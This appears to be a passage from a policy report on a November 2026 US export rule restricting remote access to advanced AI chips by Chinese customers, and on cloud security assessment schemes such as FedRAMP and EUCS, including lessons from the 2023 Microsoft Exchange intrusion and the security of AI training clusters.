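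In the meantime, BIS issued guidance. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a policy statement that exporters might need a licence for AI training chips if they knew that the resulting model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. BIS also listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips to China. The guidance gave the government grounds to act against a provider that knowingly trained models for the Chinese military, but it did little about ordinary commercial developers whose providers knew of no such use.

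### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Representative Mike Lawler's bill would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to items under export control, according to Gear Live. BIS could then require a licence for renting out remote access to controlled chips, even if no chips were shipped.

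The Senate has not passed the bill, and the companion bill was still waiting for a vote in the summer. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the bill or something similar would move forward. Nanos and colleagues still counted it among upcoming legislation on 4 December, by which time the administration had acted without it.

### How the November 2026 rule works

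BIS issued the interim final rule in force since 19 November, but says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

The rule controls a chip according to what its owner will use it for, which lawyers call an *end-use control*. A company that knows a covered chip will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to certain customers needs a licence to export the chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The rule doesn't define logging in to a chip as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule leaves BIS's old position partly intact but narrows it considerably.

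*Knowledge* includes awareness of a high probability, as it does in the Commerce Department's proposed customer checks. A server maker that ships 5,000 chips to a new company in Johor that has no obvious customers therefore has to find out who will use them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

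The control applies to customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The control covers compute supplied "to or for" such companies, so a provider also needs a licence if it knows its Singaporean tenant is renting on behalf of a Chinese laboratory.

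Compute is *significant* above 12 million TPP. It isn't entirely clear whose compute a provider must add up. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on the compute that a data centre supplies to Chinese and other D:5 companies, which suggests adding all of them together. Wiley Rein describes a limit on the compute supplied to an entity. A data centre with ten Chinese customers that each rent 500 H100s needs a licence under the first reading but may not need one under the second.

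The limit applies to a single data centre or to *linked data centres*, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. So an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings on the same network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

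The rule also applies to chips after their first sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s for a Japanese customer, and the customer leaves in 2027. If the operator then rents the chips to the Shanghai start-up, the change of use can require a licence, even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign equipment. American export law usually exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of US content, but this rule has no such exemption.

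Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for users of social networks, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption could be hard to police because a large social-media company may also train language models, and its bill for chips doesn't show which kind of system it is training.

If a data centre already served Chinese customers above the limit and continues without a licence after the ninety-day deadline of 17 February 2027, it will "face future export restrictions". For chips already installed, the main threat therefore seems to be that the operator won't be able to buy more.

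A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert them. Grunewald gives the example of a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centres. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a country licence, but it would still need a licence under the end-use control if it knew that the site would supply Chinese customers above the limit.

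Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

### What 12 million TPP could train

TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. BIS introduced it in October 2023 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Some data sheets also give a higher speed, reached by skipping zeros, but this doesn't count. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. If a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest result among them.

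An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by that gives about 760 chips. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed, so its TPP is under the limit of 21,000 that BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets for sales to China. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold.

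| Nvidia chip | Peak speed that determines TPP | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300, fastest version | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72 chips, so a data centre could rent at most two racks to Chinese customers without a licence. The start-up's 10,000 H100s total 158 million TPP, about thirteen times the limit.

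At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days. They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. That is too slow to train a model at today's frontier, but the chips could still train a very good model by the standards of two years ago. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed for AI work. A cluster of 760 chips would supply that many in about five months.

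The limit therefore allows for universities, small companies and modest models, but a developer would cross it long before it had a frontier cluster. Since the rule counts capacity, a provider can apply it before the customer has run anything, without estimating utilisation. But TPP isn't a consistent measure of what a cluster can train. At 16 bits, 200 B300s are about a third slower than 760 H100s. If a developer could do a whole run at 4 bits and 40% of peak speed, the B300s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, almost four times as much as the H100s would at 16 bits.

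### What the rule leaves out

A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s in each of fourteen unconnected data centres, for a total of 10,500. As with an order split among shell companies, training one model across these sites would be awkward, but running copies of a finished model would be easy. The linked-site provision might apply if the developer connected the sites with its own software, though fourteen unrelated providers could not easily tell. BIS's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models, so this gap matters mainly if the concern is how China uses models it already has.

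A developer with Chinese founders and investors could also avoid meeting the headquarters test by moving its head office to Singapore, provided it has no parent company in China. The required ownership checks might still reveal a Chinese company that controls it, but a founder who has simply moved is harder to classify.

Data centres in the United States may be the largest gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. BIS's summary of the new rule refers to overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Shanghai start-up may therefore need a licensed provider in Malaysia but not in Virginia. The US government can at least inspect or shut down a data centre in Virginia. But if the aim is to deny compute to Chinese developers,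 the location of the chips should hardly matter. A law that controlled access itself, as the House bill would, could cover data centres in both places.

### Legal authority

An attorney quoted by Gear Live said it is widely acknowledged that the Commerce Department has traditionally regulated goods in transit rather than access to them. BIS took the same position for seventeen years, and the House evidently thought a new law was needed. A court could take both as signs that existing law doesn't cover renting remote access to chips.

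The administration uses the end-use control to get around this. BIS already restricts chips intended for certain military uses or supercomputers, so it can argue that it is likewise restricting chips intended for Chinese tenants. This seems fairly convincing for new shipments, because the chips cross a border and the exporter knows how they will be used. It is less convincing when an operator bought its chips years ago, already had Chinese customers and has moved nothing since. BIS would then have to treat continued service as a transfer, or refuse to let the operator buy more chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if the government now says they broke the law.

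The Commerce Department may also be criticised for issuing the rule without prior notice and comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for doing so. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The same act shields export rules from much ordinary court review, so a legal challenge would be difficult even if the objections are good, and few companies that depend on BIS for licences are likely to want to bring one. The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the doubt about authority, which is a reason for Congress to pass it even if the administration thinks it already has the power.

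### Enforcement in other countries

BIS can fine an American exporter, but its inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Johor. It depends on the operator to identify its customers and report honestly, even though the operator may earn most of its revenue from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how shell companies can hide the real users of chips sold to China, and a tenant in Malaysia can do the same. Nvidia had trouble counting Megaspeed's chips, even though it had made them and had every reason to find them. Tracing a tenant's logins is harder still, because the tenant can route them through a server in a third country.

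The government's main advantage is that operators want more chips. An operator with plans to expand would risk its supply from Nvidia by hiding a large Chinese tenant. BIS can also put an operator on the Entity List, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These penalties are serious for Malaysia or Singapore, which trade heavily with the United States. They matter less to the kind of shell company that smugglers use as a buyer, which has already collected all the chips it will ever need.

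Closing the legal route also makes smuggling more profitable. A Chinese developer that can't rent chips in Malaysia may pay more for chips smuggled into China, which would be harder to monitor and impossible to switch off. The licence requirement for the five countries partly addresses this. The two parts of the rule depend on each other, because without the licence requirement, the limit on rentals could push more chips into China.

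### Lost sales and Chinese chips

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed orders, unlike cancelled ones, may still go ahead once a licence arrives or the operator finds another tenant. Nvidia can probably sell many of the chips elsewhere, because leading developers in America are also short of compute. Data-centre operators in Malaysia can't easily move their buildings, so they may bear more of the loss than the chipmakers. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

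A longer-term worry is that Chinese developers will turn to Chinese chips and their spending will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. As long as they rent Nvidia chips, they write software for those chips and Nvidia gets the revenue. How far the rule shifts developers to Chinese chips depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough of them. If they can't, demand from developers won't raise production much in the next year or two, and the rule will reduce developers' compute. If production grows quickly, the United States will have given up customers in exchange for a short delay.

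The administration has also tried to slow that growth. The rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted, which makes it harder for chip designers in countries that now need a licence to have those factories make advanced chips. China would probably have supported its own chipmakers even without the rule, because it has had a strong reason to do so since the first controls in 2022. The objection is therefore better as a warning about the long run than as a reason to expect the rule to fail at once.

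### A licence or a watch on the largest customers

Egan and Heim's 2023 plan is narrower than the new rule. It would have monitored Chinese rentals and required licences only for large rentals to organisations on the Entity List.

| Customer of a Malaysian data centre | November 2026 rule | Egan and Heim's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese university with 200 H100s | No licence, unless other Chinese customers take the site over the limit | No licence |
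| Chinese retailer with 2,000 H100s for product recommendations | Exempt | No licence, but full checks once it has used enough compute |
| The same retailer with 2,000 H100s for a chatbot | Licence | No licence, but full checks once it has used enough compute |
| Shanghai start-up with 10,000 H100s | Licence | Full checks and perhaps a report, but no licence |
| Laboratory on the Entity List with 10,000 H100s | Licence | Licence |

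The plans differ most in how they treat the start-up because their aims differ. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to know who was training large models and to be able to intervene. The administration wants China's developers to have less compute. Monitoring the start-up's training is not much use if Chinese progress in AI is itself a danger. But if the danger comes mainly from the military or from reckless developers, cutting off the retailer's chatbot loses money and goodwill for little benefit.

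Nobody put Egan and Heim's proposed monitoring into effect during the years of unrestricted renting, so we can't judge from those years whether their plan would have worked. Megaspeed's customers didn't have to pass the checks Egan and Heim proposed, and the US government had to ask Nvidia to look for the chips. But the experience is evidence against leaving rentals both legal and unmonitored.

BIS could still combine the two approaches through its licences. It could approve the retailer on condition that the data centre reports its chip-hours every month, and refuse the start-up if it had links to the military. That would preserve some business for American suppliers and give the government the information that Egan and Heim wanted. BIS would also have to judge many applications from foreign operators within ninety days, and a slow decision would have the same effect on those operators as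 a refusal.

### Early effects

Suppliers reacted faster than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive, under certain conditions. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

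Existing rentals can continue until 17 February, so the main effect on Chinese developers so far is uncertainty about the compute they were counting on for 2027. They were already short of compute. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, the Asia bureau chief of The Information, discussed why DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, have more money than they can spend on compute. Such developers can't easily replace a lost cluster by paying more, at least not legally.

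SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and keep running finished models overseas. This would fit the new limits because inference can easily be split among small sites. It would also put the largest training runs on chips inside China, where foreign providers could not track the hours of use or cut off the customer.

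## Assessing the security of cloud products

Security assessment concerns the firms that rent out computers, whereas customer checks, workload reports and export licences concern the people who rent them. A *security assessment* is a structured check of whether a cloud product meets stated security requirements. The provider, an auditor or the state can carry it out. The start-up with 10,000 H100s needs such checks as much as a hospital does, because it can't inspect the provider's staff or the software that keeps other tenants out.

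### Statements, certificates, authorisations and monitoring

Buyers often confuse four kinds of assurance:

- A *provider's own statement* describes how the provider protects its product, for example in a white paper on encryption. Nobody outside the company has checked it, although a false statement to a government customer can be fraud.
- An *auditor's certificate* records that an outside firm compared the product with a published standard, such as ISO 27001, at a certain time. Its value depends on what the standard covers and what the provider let the auditor see.
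- A *government authorisation* is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk of using a product for a particular purpose. An agency may authorise a product with known faults because its old servers are worse.
- *Continuous monitoring* supplies fresh evidence after approval, such as regular scans for known software flaws. It can reveal that a product has become less secure, but only in the ways that someone measures.

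The largest American scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), combines all four. It assesses cloud products for federal agencies. In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its own approval from "authorisation" to "certification". Each agency still decides for itself whether to authorise a product. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, told Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, that the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough.

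### How FedRAMP assesses a product

The US government created FedRAMP in December 2011 so that agencies wouldn't each have to vet the same product. Congress later put the programme into law, and the White House budget office replaced the founding policy with OMB's *FedRAMP Policy Memo*. The older of its two routes is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its usual form, it works as follows:

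1. The provider decides which machines, software and staff belong to the product, and writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control.
2. The provider hires an assessment firm that FedRAMP has approved. The firm examines the product and reports on whether it meets the controls.
3. An agency that wants the product reviews the plan and the report. If it accepts the risk, it authorises the product for its own use.
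4. FedRAMP's staff review the same package. If they approve it, the product appears as certified on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace, and other agencies can reuse the package.
5. The provider keeps reporting on new vulnerabilities and changes, and an assessor returns periodically.

An agency can start using the product after the third step, before FedRAMP has examined anything. The website also lists products still under review, and Dudley and Burke describe the listing as free advertising for the provider.

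Until 2026 a provider also needed government permission for any significant change to a certified product. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) introduced an option to notify the government instead. The permission requirement had encouraged companies to maintain separate government versions of their products, which could miss improvements made for everyone else. With notification, customers get security fixes sooner, but a harmful change can reach them before anyone outside the company has reviewed it.

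### FedRAMP 20x and AI products

FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written plan with *Key Security Indicators*, which are measurable security outcomes. For example, instead of writing a paragraph about how its staff log in, as it might under Rev5, a provider might have its systems regularly count the staff accounts that lack a second login factor and report the number in a format that FedRAMP's software can read. Knox Systems, a compliance vendor, counts 61 indicators for a product of moderate sensitivity, whereas Rev5 has more than 300 controls. Under 20x, providers also no longer need an agency sponsor.

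The scheme has four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels. In the first pilot, 26 providers submitted packages, but staff finished reviewing only 13, partly because of a government shutdown, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. Full certification opened in August 2026 for Classes A to C. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

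AI companies have been among the first users. In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for moving AI services up the queue, and a few weeks later it added ChatGPT to its priority list. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in the autumn of 2026. ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot, Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B one, and a product from Anthropic is among nearly 100 in the queue. Nobody has yet earned a 20x certification at Class D, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data. In October, FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot.

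These certifications cover finished products that civil servants use. Perplexity's, for example, covers its enterprise service and its API. FedRAMP sorts AI products into the same classes as email or accounting software, so a certification mainly shows how well the company protects an agency's questions and documents. It doesn't show whether the model gives sound answers or how the developer secures the cluster where it trained the model.

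### The European cloud scheme

The European Union has planned a cloud certificate since 2019, when its Cybersecurity Act created a framework for certifying digital products. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft of the cloud scheme, known as EUCS, in December 2020. A final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

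Unlike FedRAMP, which is a condition of selling to the federal government, EUCS certification would be voluntary unless another EU or national law required it. A certificate would be valid in every member state and useful to any buyer, including a bank or an AI developer. The 2019 act provides for three levels of assurance: basic, substantial and high. At the high level, a national authority issues the certificate or supervises the body that does, so the state has a larger part in the decision than in an ordinary commercial audit.

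The main cause of the delay is a dispute over whether the highest level should also require protection from foreign governments' orders, which is a question of jurisdiction, not technical security. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* argues for such a "High+" level but concedes that the current act lacks provisions for it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would limit certificates to technical risks and normally give ENISA one year to draft a scheme. The Commission expects work on the cloud scheme to resume.

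A one-year deadline is ambitious for an agency that has worked on this scheme since 2020, but limiting the scheme to technical matters would remove the issue that delayed it. Until the scheme is ready, European customers have to rely on national schemes and private certificates, and providers may have to pass similar audits in several countries.

### The 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online

When someone logs in to a cloud mailbox, the provider's identity system issues a *token* that grants temporary access. The system signs the token with a secret *signing key*, and the mail server opens the mailbox if the signature is genuine. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a token for any user without knowing their password.

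In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and its main competitors. It found that the hackers had broken into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

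The attack depended on two separate faults:

- **An old key still worked.** Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. It replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when the process contributed to a major outage and Microsoft stopped. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.
- **The key worked in the wrong place.** A consumer key should never have opened a government mailbox. But some of Microsoft's software didn't distinguish consumer keys from business ones, so the business mail servers accepted both.

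The two faults together let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. If only the first had existed, the group could still have read Hotmail accounts but not the State Department's official email.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time someone opened mail, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for it after the attack but had never collected the earlier records, so the Commerce Department couldn't reconstruct everything the hackers had done.

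Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but it still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen when the Board finished its work in March 2024. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, and took six months to correct it. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

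### Why earlier assessments missed the faults

The hackers had broken into GCC, a FedRAMP-approved version of Microsoft's cloud for government customers. According to the Board, this happened because federal security requirements didn't consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have checked every requirement correctly and still passed the product.

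FedRAMP assesses cloud products separately, which probably also played a part. The stolen key belonged to a consumer system that no agency had bought, so an assessor examining government email would have had little reason to ask how Microsoft protected the keys for Hotmail. Shared identity systems are among the most dangerous parts of a cloud because they connect products that assessors examine separately.

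The two faults would also have needed different checks. Because a key's age is a number, an automated indicator like those 20x uses could have flagged the 2016 key every day, if the consumer system was within its scope. Even Microsoft did not know about the confusion between consumer and business keys, so no indicator would have been set up to measure it. But a tester could have found it by signing a token with a consumer key and trying to open a business mailbox.

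The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, tried to recreate the attack. It could imitate how the hackers downloaded mail, but it couldn't forge a token because it didn't have the key. A realistic test therefore needs a provider willing to create test keys, or a regulator that can require it to.

### Proposals for new assessments

Several of the Board's 25 recommendations amount to new kinds of assessment, which are set out in the table below. The Board left some details open, particularly the evidence for special reviews and the penalties, so some entries are inferences from the purpose of the check.

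| Proposal | Who would assess | What they would see | What would follow from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special review of an approved product | Federal security experts convened by FedRAMP | The existing package, and ideally engineers, test systems and logs | FedRAMP could withhold or end its approval |
| Minimum logging | FedRAMP and its assessors, using a standard from a task force led by CISA | Records of all access to customers' business data, including by the provider's staff | The provider would have to correct the problem or risk its approval |
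| Test of identity systems and signing keys | CISA, once a year | How the provider stores and replaces keys, and whether it rejects forged tokens | CISA would publish the gap, or the provider's refusal to answer |
| Investigation after an incident | An independent board | Interviews, written answers and technical records | Public findings and recommendations, but no fine |
| Published results | CISA or FedRAMP | The outcomes of the other checks | Customers could demand repairs or leave |

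The Board wanted to reserve special reviews for the few products whose failure would do especially great harm. It also wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old approvals regularly, starting with the most widely used products. The move to 20x will achieve part of this, because every provider with a Rev5 certification will eventually need a new one. But a routine renewal doesn't bring together a team of experts to look for faults that the requirements don't cover. No special review appears in FedRAMP's public change log, which runs to mid-November 2026.

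The Board also asked for a group of technical advisers to help FedRAMP improve its requirements. The White House created one in 2024, but by September 2026 it was "effectively inoperable", according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0034 Technical Advisory Group Changes*. Technical staff had left the government, and those who remained had little time to advise FedRAMP on top of their regular jobs. FedRAMP's remedy is to borrow up to ten employees from other agencies, four days a week for up to six months. That would give it more expertise, though each adviser might leave soon after learning how the programme works.

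**Minimum logging requirements** would have helped the victims of 2023 most directly. The Board wanted providers to keep access records for at least six months and give them to customers at no extra charge. Microsoft had already stopped reserving the most useful records for its premium customers by the time the Board reported. In 2026 FedRAMP proposed revisions to all its Rev5 controls, including those for audit logs. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), the aim was to hold older products to automated assurance comparable with 20x.

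Free logs help only those customers that analyse them. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find doing so difficult. A small customer would benefit more if the provider also had to run alerts like the State Department's on its behalf.

**Tests of identity systems** could start from eight practices that the Board listed, each of which at least one major provider already used. Three of them show how much a different design could have limited the theft:

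- *Frequent automatic replacement of keys*, for example every month. Microsoft suspects that the hackers took the key in 2021. If so, monthly replacement would have made it worthless long before May 2023.
- *A record of every token issued.* Google's system relies on such records where it can, so that it can recognise a token it never issued even if the signature is perfect.
- *Separate keys for each customer.* A thief with one key could then impersonate the users of one organisation but not everyone else. Amazon and Oracle already worked in this way.

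CISA would ask each large provider which of these practices it followed and publish the answers every year. A questionnaire would be cheap, but it would mostly collect providers' own statements. Forged-token tests would give stronger evidence, and testers could use test accounts to avoid reading anyone's email.

**Independent investigation** was the Board's own job. It could not impose fines and relied on companies to take part voluntarily, yet Microsoft corrected its public account a week after telling the Board that it would soon do so. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees, while the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The department didn't need approval from Congress because the Board had been created by executive order.

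A successor would be more secure if it had a basis in statute, a fixed budget and a legal right to documents. It would also need providers to keep the evidence. Microsoft had no logs that could show how the key had left its systems, so the Board recommended that providers keep access records for signing keys for the life of each key and at least two years afterwards.

Faster reporting would also help investigators. In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed reporting deadlines that depend on the product's class. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, they range from 15 minutes to one hour for Class D and from one hour to one business day for Class C.

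**Publishing results** has advanced the most, at least for simple checks. Since July 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace has shown which certified products are "in remediation" or under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP also emails every provider's security contact once a quarter to see whether anyone answers. In the July test, it received replies for 652 products. It received none for ten others despite repeated reminders, and began revoking their certifications.

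The test measures very little, but it has a clear requirement, a public result and a real penalty. A test of signing keys could have all three. It is harder to know whether FedRAMP would revoke the certification of a product that much of the government uses.

### Paperwork without security

FedRAMP's handling of GCC High, another Microsoft product, is the best evidence for the common objections to security assessment. GCC High is a more protected version of Microsoft's office software for agencies and military contractors. The Justice Department authorised it in early 2020, and FedRAMP's staff began their own review that April.

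The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data travelled inside the product and where Microsoft encrypted it. According to Dudley and Burke, Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft did not provide enough detail in three years of requests, even for email alone. Microsoft's representative said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that the company had provided the information in other ways. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and restarted it in 2024 with a new team. That team examined only two of the product's many services, found fundamental problems in both and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging the product's overall security. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, because several agencies already used it.

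Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, called this "security theater". That criticism is fair to the final decision but less fair to the reviewers. Although the diagrams were paperwork, the reviewers learned by asking for them that Microsoft couldn't or wouldn't show where it protected the data. FedRAMP's failure was to approve the product without an answer.

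Written plans can also omit important facts. In 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain sensitive government systems. The arrangement also covered GCC High, but the security plan Microsoft gave the Justice Department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft maintains that it told department officials by other means before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

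20x should reduce the problem by replacing some descriptions with measurements, but producing measurements can become a paperwork exercise too. Providers had until 7 December 2026 to adopt new rules for finding, ranking and reporting vulnerabilities. Coalfire, an assessment firm, reports critics' warning that companies might rush to meet the reporting requirements without making their products much safer. For example, a provider could replace its keys on schedule but store the new ones carelessly. The best safeguard is probably to combine automatic indicators with a few unannounced tests by people trying to break in.

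### Slow approval

Companies and agencies have complained for years that FedRAMP takes too long, but FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had eliminated the backlog of Rev5 applications and cut the final review to under 30 days.

Delay can make an assessment less effective. While FedRAMP waited for Microsoft's diagrams, GCC High spread from the Justice Department to other agencies and to military contractors. Each new user made it more disruptive for FedRAMP to refuse authorization, so Microsoft's position improved the longer it failed to satisfy the reviewers. A provider with a weaker product and a smaller market share would not have had this advantage.

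Speeding up reviews doesn't help if reviewers do it only by asking for less evidence. Over three years, FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours reviewing GCC High, or about twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. That is very little for a product that size, and most of the delay came from waiting. A better rule would set a deadline for the provider to supply the evidence, and automatically end any temporary approval if the provider missed it. Before agencies adopt a product widely, they should also plan how they would switch to another, because they can't realistically enforce the deadline if they have no alternative.

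### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Providers choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor that is too strict may lose the client. Dudley and Burke report that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms hired to assess GCC High, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get all the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew assessors might leave criticism out of their official reports.

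Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every required diagram. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which the firm disputed. GSA denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

Private audits save taxpayers money, and assessment firms can hire specialists faster than the government can. But FedRAMP now has fewer people to check the firms' work. ProPublica warned that the smaller staff has serious implications for security as agencies adopt AI tools that use sensitive information.

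The simplest reform would be for FedRAMP to assign each provider's assessor. Providers would pay into a common fund, and the assessor would receive its fee whatever it concluded. FedRAMP could also have a second firm repeat a small sample of assessments and publish how often the two disagreed. Providers would lose some control over timing and cost, and an assigned assessor might know less about an unusual product. For the largest clouds, these drawbacks are modest compared with the risk, since one missed fault can affect thousands of customers.

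### What the assessments leave out for AI clusters

FedRAMP applies to cloud services that federal agencies buy. A specialised cloud such as Volta can rent chips to AI developers without entering the programme if it has no federal customers. The start-up with 10,000 H100s may therefore have to judge the provider's security from only the provider's statements and a private certificate. It could ask for more in its contract, but a small customer competing for scarce chips has little bargaining power.

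A federal certification for a developer's chatbot doesn't fill the gap. Suppose the start-up finishes training and sells its model to an agency through a certified service. The assessors would examine the servers that answer the agency's questions. But the training cluster could be at another company, with its own copy of the weights, and the researchers may have further copies elsewhere, so a thief could target whichever copy is least protected. Since November 2026 the Marketplace has listed the outside services each product depends on and shown which are certified. That can reveal a weak supplier of the finished product, but not one that the developer used only for training.

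Most of the requirements also focus on customers' data, such as emails and health records, but a cluster needs additional checks. When a developer rents whole physical servers, for example, the previous tenant might have left malicious code in the machines' built-in software. An assessor would have to verify that the provider wipes and checks that software between customers, and that the fast network linking the chips doesn't let one tenant reach another's machines.

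Theft can also happen too quickly for periodic checks to catch. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The deadlines that FedRAMP proposed for Class C would give a provider at least an hour to report the incident. Logs would help investigators afterwards, but only an automatic limit on outgoing data could stop the copying in time. Security levels for model weights address how strong such defences should be against different attackers.

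The hackers who used a stolen key to get into Microsoft email accounts in 2023 could also have used it to open other Microsoft cloud services. A similar key to the identity system of a cloud that stores several developers' AI models could give a thief access to all of them at once, through requests that appear to come from legitimate users. An assessor of such a cloud should therefore first find out how many customers one stolen key would expose.

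## Supervising cloud providers as critical infrastructure

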